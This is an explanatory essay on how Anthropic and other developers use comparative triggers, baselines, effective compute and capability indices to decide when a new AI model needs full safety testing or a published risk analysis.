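# "Notably more capable": how AI developers decide whether a new model needs full safety testing

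## Why compare a new model with an earlier one before testing it?

A frontier safety policy is a set of published rules for how an AI developer tests its most advanced models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and acts on the results. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Some governments now require developers to publish such frameworks, though Anthropic (2026), on a web page updated on 2 December, still describes its own as voluntary.

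Thorough testing takes weeks, and developers release models often. Under some policies, the developer therefore starts by quickly comparing the new model with one it already understands, and runs the full tests only if the new model is sufficiently better. For some time, Anthropic asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. Since February 2026, the company has used a related phrase, "significantly more capable", to decide when it must publish a new risk analysis.

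The comparison rests on a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will apply certain stronger safeguards. The level of ability that triggers those safeguards is called a capability threshold, and the developer sets it in advance. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold is the ability to substitute for the few hundred world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, since harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society has prepared. Developers use this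 proxy because they can measure what a model does far more reliably than they can estimate the probability of an attack.

### What full testing involves

The cheapest tests are automated. A computer gives the model a large set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field such as virology try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful it is. In an uplift trial, researchers have participants attempt a task with the model's help and compare their results with those of people who had less help or none. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts red-teamed that model on biology and gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4. They described it as a "force multiplier" that saved time but did not consistently offer new insights. In a separate uplift trial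 on virology protocols, the work contained an average of 4.3 critical failures.

(A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and their results. Anthropic issues one with each release. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, a broader public assessment of the risks from its models.)

A comprehensive assessment combines such evidence into an argument about whether the model is near a capability threshold. This can be a lot of work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to map the likely routes from model to catastrophe and argue that it had left out no important ones. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and check that low scores weren't caused by badly built tests. Testers also had to draw out the model's full ability through prompting,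 tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), a process called elicitation. They had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its refusals, so they also tested versions without the safety training that could hide a dangerous skill. Finally, they had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic hoped to finish all this, and decide what to do, within about a month. The report then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy.

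Outside testing adds to the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It used a questionnaire, a staff interview and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. The examination covered only one domain, AI research and development, and METR called the result a preliminary assessment.

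Laboratory studies are slower still. In a post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. The company can therefore no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. So it supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people carry out physical laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more capable models exist by the time they end.

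Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing a third model's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Testers could not fit a month-long assessment into the three-week gap between the first two unless they worked on both models at once. That pace may not last. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

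### The case for testing some models less

Anthropic's general argument is that risk governance should be "proportional". In its 2025 policy, it wrote that matching safeguards to risk lets it "allocate resources efficiently" and leaves "more flexibility for lower-risk systems". That passage is about safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to tests, because experts who spend a month testing a model that hardly differs from the last one can't spend that month on a model that differs more.

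Anthropic also has some experience with frequent full testing. The first version of its policy called for a full round every three months. When the company revised the policy in October 2024, it explained that this schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and had left less room for improving the methods. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the last round before the revision had finished three days late because the teams wanted more time for elicitation. Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. The revision extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

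This is one company's account of its own work, and it published no measurement of how much the rush had hurt the tests. I think the account is still believable, because the admission about missing techniques is unflattering. It supports doing fewer rounds of testing but doesn't tell a developer which rounds to drop. Testing at longer fixed intervals would save as much effort as comparing models, but it would treat three idle months the same as three months with a large jump in ability. A comparison is supposed to focus testing where abilities have changed.

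### Two different questions

A developer with a newly trained model can ask whether its capabilities have reached a dangerous level, and whether it differs enough from a familiar model to need a new assessment. Capability thresholds address the first question and can be applied without comparing the model to another. For the second, the developer can use a comparative trigger, a rule that requires more testing or analysis when a model is sufficiently more capable than a stated baseline.

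Whether a new model is dangerous depends on both how capable its predecessor was and how much the new model improves on it. A model may be far more capable than a weak predecessor and still be harmless. But if the predecessor was just below the threshold for dangerous capability, even a slight improvement may be enough to cross it.

A quick comparison with an older model, called the preliminary assessment, can screen a new model for danger. Suppose danger begins at 100 on some scale of ability, full testing has put the older model at 60, and the comparison clears any new model less than 20 points better. Any model it clears is then below 80, well short of 100, so the developer can apply its finding about the older model to the new one and skip the full tests. But if the older model were at 90, the same rule would clear a new model at 105, which is past the point where danger begins.

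Comparing a new model with an earlier one is only as reliable as the safety margin that the last full assessment established, and developers do not know that margin well. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the level considered dangerous. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation did not support confident predictions of how large the buffer should be. But if a model was "just barely below" a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less further training than usual until stronger safeguards were in place.

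Two system cards from September 2026 show both kinds of reasoning. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had passed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons. Three weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it reached the same verdict and based much of its argument on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from the older model and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic did not use the comparison as a substitute for testing Opus 5.5. But to the extent that the verdict on Opus 5.5 relied on the one for Mythos 5.1, it was subject to the same uncertainty.

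Regulation uses a similar kind of screening. Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and using capability thresholds to decide on safeguards. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The EU's AI Act uses a filter like this, set at 10^25 operations. That number is fixed, whereas the baseline in a comparative trigger changes as the developer tests new models.

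### The four parts of a comparative trigger

Any such rule has to settle four things.

The developer needs a baseline to compare the new model with. This could be the last model the company tested in full, every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, or the external frontier, which is the most capable models available from other developers.

Developers can compare a new model with an earlier one using scores on tests in risky domains, or using a capability index, which is a single score for general ability estimated statistically from many benchmarks. They can also use effective compute, which expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it.

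The comparison needs a threshold for how large a difference counts. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave a number, a fourfold increase in effective compute. The 2026 policy uses the word "significantly" without a number, which leaves more to the judgment of whoever decides.

The comparison also needs a consequence. Under the 2025 policy, a large enough gap led to a comprehensive assessment, while a smaller one meant that "no further testing is necessary". Under the 2026 policy, if Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks without waiting for the next Risk Report. An error in the comparison is much more serious under the 2025 policy, where it could cancel tests, than under the 2026 policy, where it could delay the analysis.

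### False alarms and misses

A screen can raise a false alarm by sending a model to full testing when it isn't a real advance, or it can miss a real advance by clearing it. For example, a developer might release 20 models, four of which are real advances. If the screen flags three of those four and two of the other 16, it has produced one miss and two false alarms.

| | Screen flags it | Screen clears it | Total |
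|---|---|---|---|
| Real advance | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No real advance | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The developer runs five comprehensive assessments instead of 20. The screen was right about 17 of the 20 models, or 85%, but overall accuracy is a bad way to judge a tool like this, because a screen that never flagged anything would have been right about 16. It matters more that the screen missed one of the four real advances.

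The screen saved 15 assessments but missed one advance, so it is better than testing every model only if that miss does less damage than the 15 assessments would cost. A more sensitive screen might catch all four advances with, say, six false alarms. That would require ten assessments, half as many as testing every model, and would be the better choice for anyone who considers a miss worse than five extra assessments. In general, if a full assessment costs *C*, a miss does damage *M*, and the full assessment would reliably find the problem, testing is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is a real advance exceeds *C*/*M*. For example, if a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment, testing is worthwhile when that probability is above 2%.

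A company has good reasons to put *M* well above *C* when a negative result ends the testing. A false alarm leads to a month of testing that finds nothing new, so the company discovers the mistake and loses only the month. After a miss, the model goes to customers with the safeguards that suited its predecessor, and the company has no test results that could show the mistake. It may find out from the next scheduled round of testing, from users, or from an accident.

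But a real advance is not always dangerous. If none of the four in the example had come near a capability threshold, missing any of them would have done no harm. Existing safeguards also limit the damage. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological protections it had used on earlier models with stronger safeguards, so underestimating the model's skill in biology would have mattered less than it would for a model with no such protections. False alarms also do more than take up staff time if they crowd the schedule, as Anthropic found with its three-month cycle, because rushed comprehensive assessments can miss things too.

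Nobody can estimate *C* and *M* reliably, but which one is larger is clear enough to affect how a rule handles doubtful cases. The 2025 policy allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to order a comprehensive assessment of a model that had not met the stated criteria, but its passage on preliminary assessments did not give the officer the power to waive one for a model that had.

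## What does Anthropic's rule say, and which model is the baseline?

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Each version requires the company to act once its models have progressed far enough beyond an earlier one. The versions differ in how much progress is enough, which earlier model is the baseline, and what the company must do.

### The fourfold interval of 2023

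In the first version of its rule, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models, including those still in training, for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. If a training run was going to raise a model's effective compute from 1 unit to 20, the company would have to test the model at 4 and again at 16, before the run finished.

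This version had no preliminary assessment. Anthropic allowed itself to start with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and run thorough ones only if the model scored well. But the simple tests measured the new model's own capabilities and required no comparison with an older model.

Anthropic chose a fourfold interval between tests to fit its sixfold buffer. The buffer was the gap between the warning level, the test result at which the company would stop and reconsider, and the level of capability it considered dangerous. If a model falls just short of the warning level, Anthropic can scale it up fourfold before testing again, and the model will still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the dangerous level. With a threefold buffer, a model could pass the dangerous level between two tests.

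The buffer was hard to establish in practice. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to show a sixfold margin and had instead relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure but kept the fourfold one, even though the fourfold figure had lost its original justification.

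### "Notably more capable"

The October 2024 revision, version 2.0, introduced the preliminary assessment. Anthropic would use it to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if at least one of two things was true:

- It did notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a gain of fourfold or more in effective compute.
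- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic's rule counted months as well as effective compute because the company had no metric for capability gains made after pretraining. It defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model, which is a model before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. Better fine-tuning, prompts and tools can make the finished product much more capable without changing that figure.

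Counting months is crude, since some half-years bring much more progress than others. But unlike a test score, the criterion also works for a model that nobody has changed. Anthropic applied the preliminary assessment to existing models as well as new ones. A model it fully assessed in January could therefore need another full assessment in July, because people had had six months to learn how to get better performance from it.

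If a model met neither criterion, testing ended there unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for more. Anthropic revised other parts of the policy in March and May 2025 but kept the wording of this rule in version 2.2.

The new rule lengthened the calendar interval and dropped the explicit promise to test partway through a training run. Anthropic said only that it planned to track effective compute during pretraining. But each comprehensive assessment now had to establish more than test scores.

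### The dispute over "routinely"

Anthropic promised to do preliminary assessments "routinely", without saying how often. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from October 2024, a critic objected to that word and argued that the company should commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that the objection contradicted itself, because the critic had asked for a comprehensive assessment every six months after describing the policy as already requiring one.

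The critic replied with an example in which "routinely" means every two months and a preliminary assessment falls five and a half months after the last comprehensive one. Six months have not passed, so that assessment does not trigger a comprehensive one. The next preliminary assessment comes at seven and a half months, and the company learns only then that it must do a comprehensive assessment. Another commenter added that the revision seemed to govern when an assessment had to start, whereas the 2023 rule had implied a deadline for finishing it. That would also explain why the company had overrun the old interval by three days.

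The critic was right about the text, but there is a partial answer that neither side gave. Under version 2.0, testing and the decision that follows should "ideally" end within about a month of a model reaching the "notably more capable" standard. If a model reaches the standard at six months, whether or not anyone has checked, the target date is around month seven, so a preliminary assessment at seven and a half months would be late. But "ideally" and "about" make this a target, so a company that missed it would not clearly have broken its policy.

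The two sides mostly agreed on what Anthropic would do. The critic accepted that the company surely meant to test at least every six months, but complained mainly that vague wording made it hard to compare developers' commitments. The critic also wanted a policy that would be adequate if a less careful company adopted it, and invited the employee to state the six-month promise explicitly.

A six-week delay would have mattered little in 2024. The same gap affects the fourfold criterion, where it could matter more. A model can pass the fourfold mark on any day, but the rule has no effect until someone measures it. The critic expected this to become a problem as models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. Tests from the past six months would then no longer be reassuring, and the critic would want developers to test the final model before release. The critic conceded that this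 would delay releases and give developers a reason to rush the tests.

### From more tests to a published analysis

By early 2026 Anthropic was less sure that its latest models were comfortably below its capability thresholds. One threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling that out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

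Anthropic had already made a separate promise because of this problem. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The baseline was one named model, and any model that clearly exceeded it would get a report whether or not Anthropic thought it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report under this promise.

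Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the split between preliminary and comprehensive assessments. Anthropic would instead publish regular Risk Reports covering every publicly deployed model, with test results for each, however little a model differed from the last one. If Anthropic released a model between reports and judged it "significantly more capable" than those in the most recent report, it would publish a discussion of how the model changed that report's analysis. This discussion could appear in the model's system card.

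Anthropic gave several reasons in its post announcing the change. Its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, because models clearly came close to them but testers could not tell whether they had crossed. The company applied the stronger safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

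The policy mainly cites a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add another reason that they attribute to the company. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

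These are reasons for changing the thresholds and their safeguards, but Anthropic did not explain in the post why it dropped the fourfold figure or the "notably more capable" rule. The ambiguity of the thresholds is probably the most relevant reason. If a company can't say how far its current model is from a threshold, it can't conclude much from learning that the next model is only slightly better.

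A small capability gap no longer exempts a model from any tests, but Anthropic now has to do less when the gap is large. Until 2026, a model that met the standard had to go through a comprehensive assessment. Under the new rule, Anthropic must publish an analysis of such a model but does not have to run any particular tests to support it. The company promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk in its Risk Reports, but these are published on a schedule and may come months after the release.

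### What the current rule covers

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all models whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The analysis covers that model's relevant risks, for example how its capabilities and behaviour affect earlier conclusions.

Anthropic attaches no number to "significantly", though it uses numbers elsewhere in the same document. One of its thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, and Anthropic explains in a footnote that if normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, double the rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold. Anthropic could have kept a figure for the comparison too, but it had warned in 2024 that effective compute was a fairly new concept and that the company might replace it.

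The rule names three areas of risk:

- **Chemical and biological weapons production.** This includes help with known weapons and with new ones.
- **High-stakes misalignment.** The concern is AI with wide access to sensitive systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research and development.** This means AI that could replace large teams of top researchers, or greatly speed up their work, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research itself.

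The list does not include cyber operations. In 2023 Anthropic named cyber threats as an example of catastrophic misuse, and from 2024 it kept them under "ongoing assessment" without setting a threshold. In version 3.0 it removed its references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear risks. Williams and Freund note that the company gave no explanation, and suggest that it may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

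As written, the list of areas determines which older models count as baselines, but not what the new model has to be better at. If a model had improved greatly at hacking and at nothing else, Anthropic could reasonably decide that it was or was not "significantly more capable". Even if Anthropic decided that it was, the required analysis would not have to cover cyberattacks.

Anthropic has a separate rule for models it uses only inside the company, which compares risks instead of capabilities. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all models for which it has publicly analysed such risks. The rule does not cover weapons production, presumably because the company worries more about outsiders building weapons than about its own staff doing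 so.

Comparing risks makes sense for internal models because the danger depends heavily on what a model is allowed to do. The same model is riskier if it can change the code that trains its successor than if it only answers questions. No comparison is needed in one case. If Anthropic deploys an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, it must include that model in the next Risk Report covering that period.

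The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, not from the day its staff start using the model, and the policy sets no time limit for making that determination. If staff start using the model on 1 March and Anthropic makes its determination on 1 April, the analysis is due by 1 May. If Anthropic takes until 1 June, the analysis is due by 1 July. Williams and Freund nevertheless welcome the attention to internal models, since a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it.

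### How the baseline has moved

The size of a gap depends on where the measurement starts, and Anthropic has changed the starting point several times.

| Version | Baseline for a new public model | Gain that counts | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | The level at the last fourfold step | Fourfold effective compute; also every three months | Test for dangerous capabilities |
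| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The last model to go through a comprehensive assessment | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | Carry out a comprehensive assessment |
| 3.0 to 3.2 (February to April 2026) | The models in the most recent Risk Report | "Significantly more capable" | Publish a discussion of how the model changes the report |
| 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | "Significantly more capable" | Publish an analysis of the model's risks |

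Under version 2, the baseline was the last model Anthropic had fully assessed, which was not necessarily the strongest. Suppose the company fully assessed a flagship model with an effective compute of 10 and then a smaller model with 2. A new flagship at 11 would have only 1.1 times the old flagship's effective compute but 5.5 times the baseline's, so it would go to full testing. The rule could therefore trigger unnecessary testing, but it was unlikely to let a model skip testing it needed.

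Version 3.0 replaced the single baseline model with a group of models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept this baseline for public releases but changed the one for internal models. Under Version 3.0, the company compared an internal model's risks with those of its public models. From April, it compared them with those of models in any earlier Risk Report, which could include other internal models. Anthropic described Version 3.1 as mostly a clarification, and its changelog does not list this change separately.

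The larger change came in version 3.3, in May. Anthropic summarised it as refining its approach to "off-cycle updates", meaning analyses published between Risk Reports. A model now becomes part of the baseline as soon as Anthropic has analysed the model's risks in a Risk Report, a system card or any other public document.

A new model needs its own analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model in this group, so adding a model to the group can raise the threshold but never lower it. In a hypothetical example, a Risk Report in February covers model A. In April the company releases a much stronger model, B, and publishes an analysis of its risks. In May it releases C, which is only slightly better than B. Under version 3.0, the baseline in May would still be A, so C would need its own analysis, which would mostly repeat the one for B. Under version 3.3, B is part of the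 baseline, so C needs no new analysis. Anthropic did not give a reason for the change, but avoiding this repetition would be a sensible one.

On a literal reading of the new wording, a public analysis of any one of the three areas is enough to put a model in the baseline. If Anthropic had published an analysis of a powerful internal model's misalignment risk but not its weapons risk, it could then release a public model of about the same ability without analysing whether that model could help someone make a weapon. The rule would not require that analysis because the public model is not significantly more capable than the internal one. Anthropic may well intend the comparison to be made separately for each area, but that is not written in the rule.

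### How small steps add up

A baseline that moves with every release can hide a large gain. Suppose a company has fully assessed model A and then releases B, C and D, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. The trigger is a fourfold gain, as in Anthropic's policy before 2026.

| Release | Total gain over A | Gain over the last fully assessed model | Gain over the previous release |
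|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3-fold | 3-fold: no trigger | 3-fold: no trigger |
| C | 9-fold | 9-fold: full assessment | 3-fold: no trigger |
| D | 27-fold | 3-fold, since C is now the baseline: no trigger | 3-fold: no trigger |

If the baseline stays at the last fully assessed model, the second release triggers an assessment. If the company updates the baseline at every release, no release triggers one, even though D is 27 times A. More generally, suppose each release gains a factor *g* over the previous one and an assessment requires a larger factor *k*. Updating the baseline every time means that no release triggers an assessment, even though the total gain after *n* releases is *g*^*n*. With a fixed baseline, the first release for which *g*^*n* reaches *k* triggers one.

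This matters for safety because several steps can together use up the margin even though no single one looks large. Suppose A was a factor of six below the danger level, as in Anthropic's original buffer. B is then still a factor of two below it, but C is past it. The fixed baseline requires full testing for C, but the moving one does not.

Anthropic's version 2 rule kept the baseline fixed until the next comprehensive assessment, so it did not have this problem with gains that effective compute could measure. The six-month criterion limited how long other gains could build up, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment if a series of small steps looked worrying. Version 3.0 also kept the baseline fixed between Risk Reports, but since version 3.3 a system card can set a new baseline at every release.

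The current rule has a safeguard against this. A model joins the baseline only if Anthropic has publicly analysed its risks, which is what the trigger would have required. If Anthropic released B without such an analysis, A would remain the baseline and C would count as a ninefold gain over A. So small steps can escape the trigger only if Anthropic has published some analysis of the risks of each one.

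How much this helps depends on the quality of what Anthropic publishes. The policy sets no minimum depth for an analysis that brings a model into the baseline. In the system card for B, Anthropic might argue that B is much like A, so the conclusions about A still hold. It could then make the same argument for C by comparing it with B, and for D by comparing it with C. Each system card would count as a public analysis, but all of them would rest on the original tests of A.

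The Risk Reports are the main protection against such a chain. Anthropic must cover every public model in them, assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, and discuss whether it thinks any capability threshold has been crossed. It therefore has to consider how capable D is, not only how much D differs from C. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together to avoid repetition, but it has to justify the grouping.

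This protection limits how long small steps can accumulate, but not how large the total gain can become. Since July, a Risk Report has only had to cover models that were public on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made that change to avoid having to add very recent developments to a long report at short notice. If a company releases a model the day after that date and publishes the next report six months after the current one, about seven months can pass before a Risk Report covers the model. B, C and D could all come out in that time, two months apart, and the company would already be 27-fold beyond A when a Risk Report first covered any of them.

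## How is the size of a capability difference measured?

A fourfold gain in effective compute begins as a difference between two test scores. To turn that difference into a multiple of the baseline's training compute, a developer needs a family of models that share a design but differ in compute. The calculation has four steps:

1. Test several models from the baseline's family, plot their scores against training compute, and fit a curve.
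2. Give the new model the same tests.
3. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score.
4. Divide that amount by the compute that went into the baseline.

The measure doesn't use the new model's own training compute, so it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. If a better method gets a model to a score that would have required four times the compute with the old method, the gain is fourfold, even if both models were trained with the same amount of compute.

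### A worked example

Suppose scores in the baseline's family rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If the baseline used 1 unit of compute and scored 50, a model in that family would score 60 with 10 units and 70 with 100. A gain of *d* points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(*d*/10).

| Gain in score | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.0-fold |
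| 5 points | 3.2-fold |
| 6 points | 4.0-fold |
| 7 points | 5.0-fold |
| 10 points | 10-fold |

A fourfold trigger therefore corresponds to a gain of about 6 points. A new model that scores 55 has gained 5 points, or 3.2-fold, so it falls below the trigger. But if the measured gain could be wrong by 2 points either way, the true gain could be anywhere from 3 to 7 points (twofold to fivefold), and the developer can't tell whether the model has reached the trigger. An error of 2 points is not unusual. If a model gets half the answers right on a test of about 600 questions, its score has a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone.

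A developer could allow for measurement error by lowering the threshold for full testing. To catch every true gain of 6 points despite errors of up to 2 points, it would have to require full testing at a measured gain of 4 points, or 2.5-fold, and so fully test more models whose true gain is smaller than 6 points. Anthropic's fourfold rule included no such allowance.

The curve is uncertain too. New flagship models have often used more compute than any earlier model, so the developer may have to extend the curve beyond the largest model in the family and assume that the trend continues. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a plan to use a weighted combination of datasets in fields such as coding and science, but calls the method an open research question.

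The straight line in the example can't continue indefinitely, because no model can score above 100%. The curve flattens as scores approach that maximum, and the test is saturated when the best models score too close to it to be told apart. Suppose the curve rises by only 2 points per tenfold increase in compute. A fourfold increase then adds 1.2 points, and a 2-point error in the score makes the compute estimate ten times too high or too low. At 100%, the score can't be converted to a single compute estimate, because any amount of compute above some level gives the same score. The developer then needs harder tests, and has to run them on the older models as well to fit a new curve.

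### Gains made after pretraining

Effective compute works best for pretraining, because researchers have found a fairly regular relationship between the compute used in pretraining and a model's general performance. Improvements made after pretraining don't fit that relationship as well.

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The gains from this extra compute follow a different curve from those of pretraining, and they tend to be largest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming. Tools can raise a score suddenly without further pretraining. For example, a model with a search engine can look up yesterday's news, which earlier training could not have taught it. Scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work and passes information between steps, does not need to change the model.

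One test of AI research skills, in which models try to make a piece of code run faster, shows how much scaffolding can matter. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup and the newer Mythos Preview a 399-fold one. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. Comparing the 427-fold and 399-fold results without accounting for the different scaffolds would make the older model seem better at the task.

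Researchers can still express such gains in compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) does this for techniques published by then, using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. This is the estimated training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the score of a model with it, divided by the compute used to train the latter. It is the same ratio as effective compute, applied to a single technique.

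| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks |
| Teaching the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model pick the best | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark |
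| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | More than 3,900 on following instructions, nothing on many language tests |

Most of these figures are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues relied on published scores instead of running their own experiments. For example, a small model with tools had outscored GPT-3 on several tests. They estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests the tools were worth at least a 20-fold increase in compute. They did not have high confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group.

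The estimates describe models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since built several of the techniques into their products, especially step-by-step reasoning. Asking a 2026 model to reason step by step won't produce another ninefold gain if it already does so. The figures are still useful for judging the rule that Anthropic wrote a year later. Most of the techniques gave more than a fivefold gain on the benchmarks they helped with, so any one of those could have crossed the fourfold threshold there by itself. Fine-tuning for the techniques typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

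A gain like this is also narrower than a gain of the same size from more pretraining, which usually helps with almost everything. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. In the most extreme case, in the last row of the table, the same fine-tuning is worth a factor of thousands on one kind of test and nothing on others. Any single figure for that technique would depend mostly on which tests it included.

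Such uneven gains are hard to combine in one metric, so Anthropic counted six calendar months instead. Under that criterion, though, a developer could adopt a technique in the first week that yields a 20-fold gain and have no reason to test again for almost six months.

### One score from many tests

A capability index measures the difference without converting it into compute. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks on a single scale. It uses item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who answered different questions.

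In the basic version, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This gives an S-shaped curve. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 150 scores 50%, one at 155 scores 73%, one at 160 scores 88%, and one at 170 scores 98%. Moving from 150 to 155 adds 23 percentage points, while moving from 170 to 175 adds about one. Epoch AI notes that on benchmarks with steeper curves, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so these saturate quickly. Benchmarks with shallower curves can separate models over a wider range of capability.

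None of these values is known in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the scores at once. Not every model needs to have taken every test. If an old model took only easy tests and a new one only hard tests, a third model that took both shows how much harder the hard ones are. The index can therefore compare models from periods that have few tests in common.

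The scores fix only the relative positions of the models, so Epoch has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. A gain of 2 points is therefore a tenth of the distance between those two models.

Gains of 2 points on the index aren't all equally important. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The spacing between scores depends on the statistical model's assumptions. If a 3-point gain triggered full testing, it could therefore represent a small practical difference at one level and a large one at another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four separate abilities for each model, since one number can hide an unusual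 strength.

The index, which its launch post describes as "saturation-proof", can still compare models after individual benchmarks have saturated, but only while harder ones are available. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how quickly precision falls without them. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on a very hard set of mathematics problems puts a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% on the same set puts it at 176, give or take 4. The same post warns against taking the exact curves seriously, but near the top of any S-shaped curve, a wide range of capabilities produces almost the same score.

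### What Anthropic's index can tell apart

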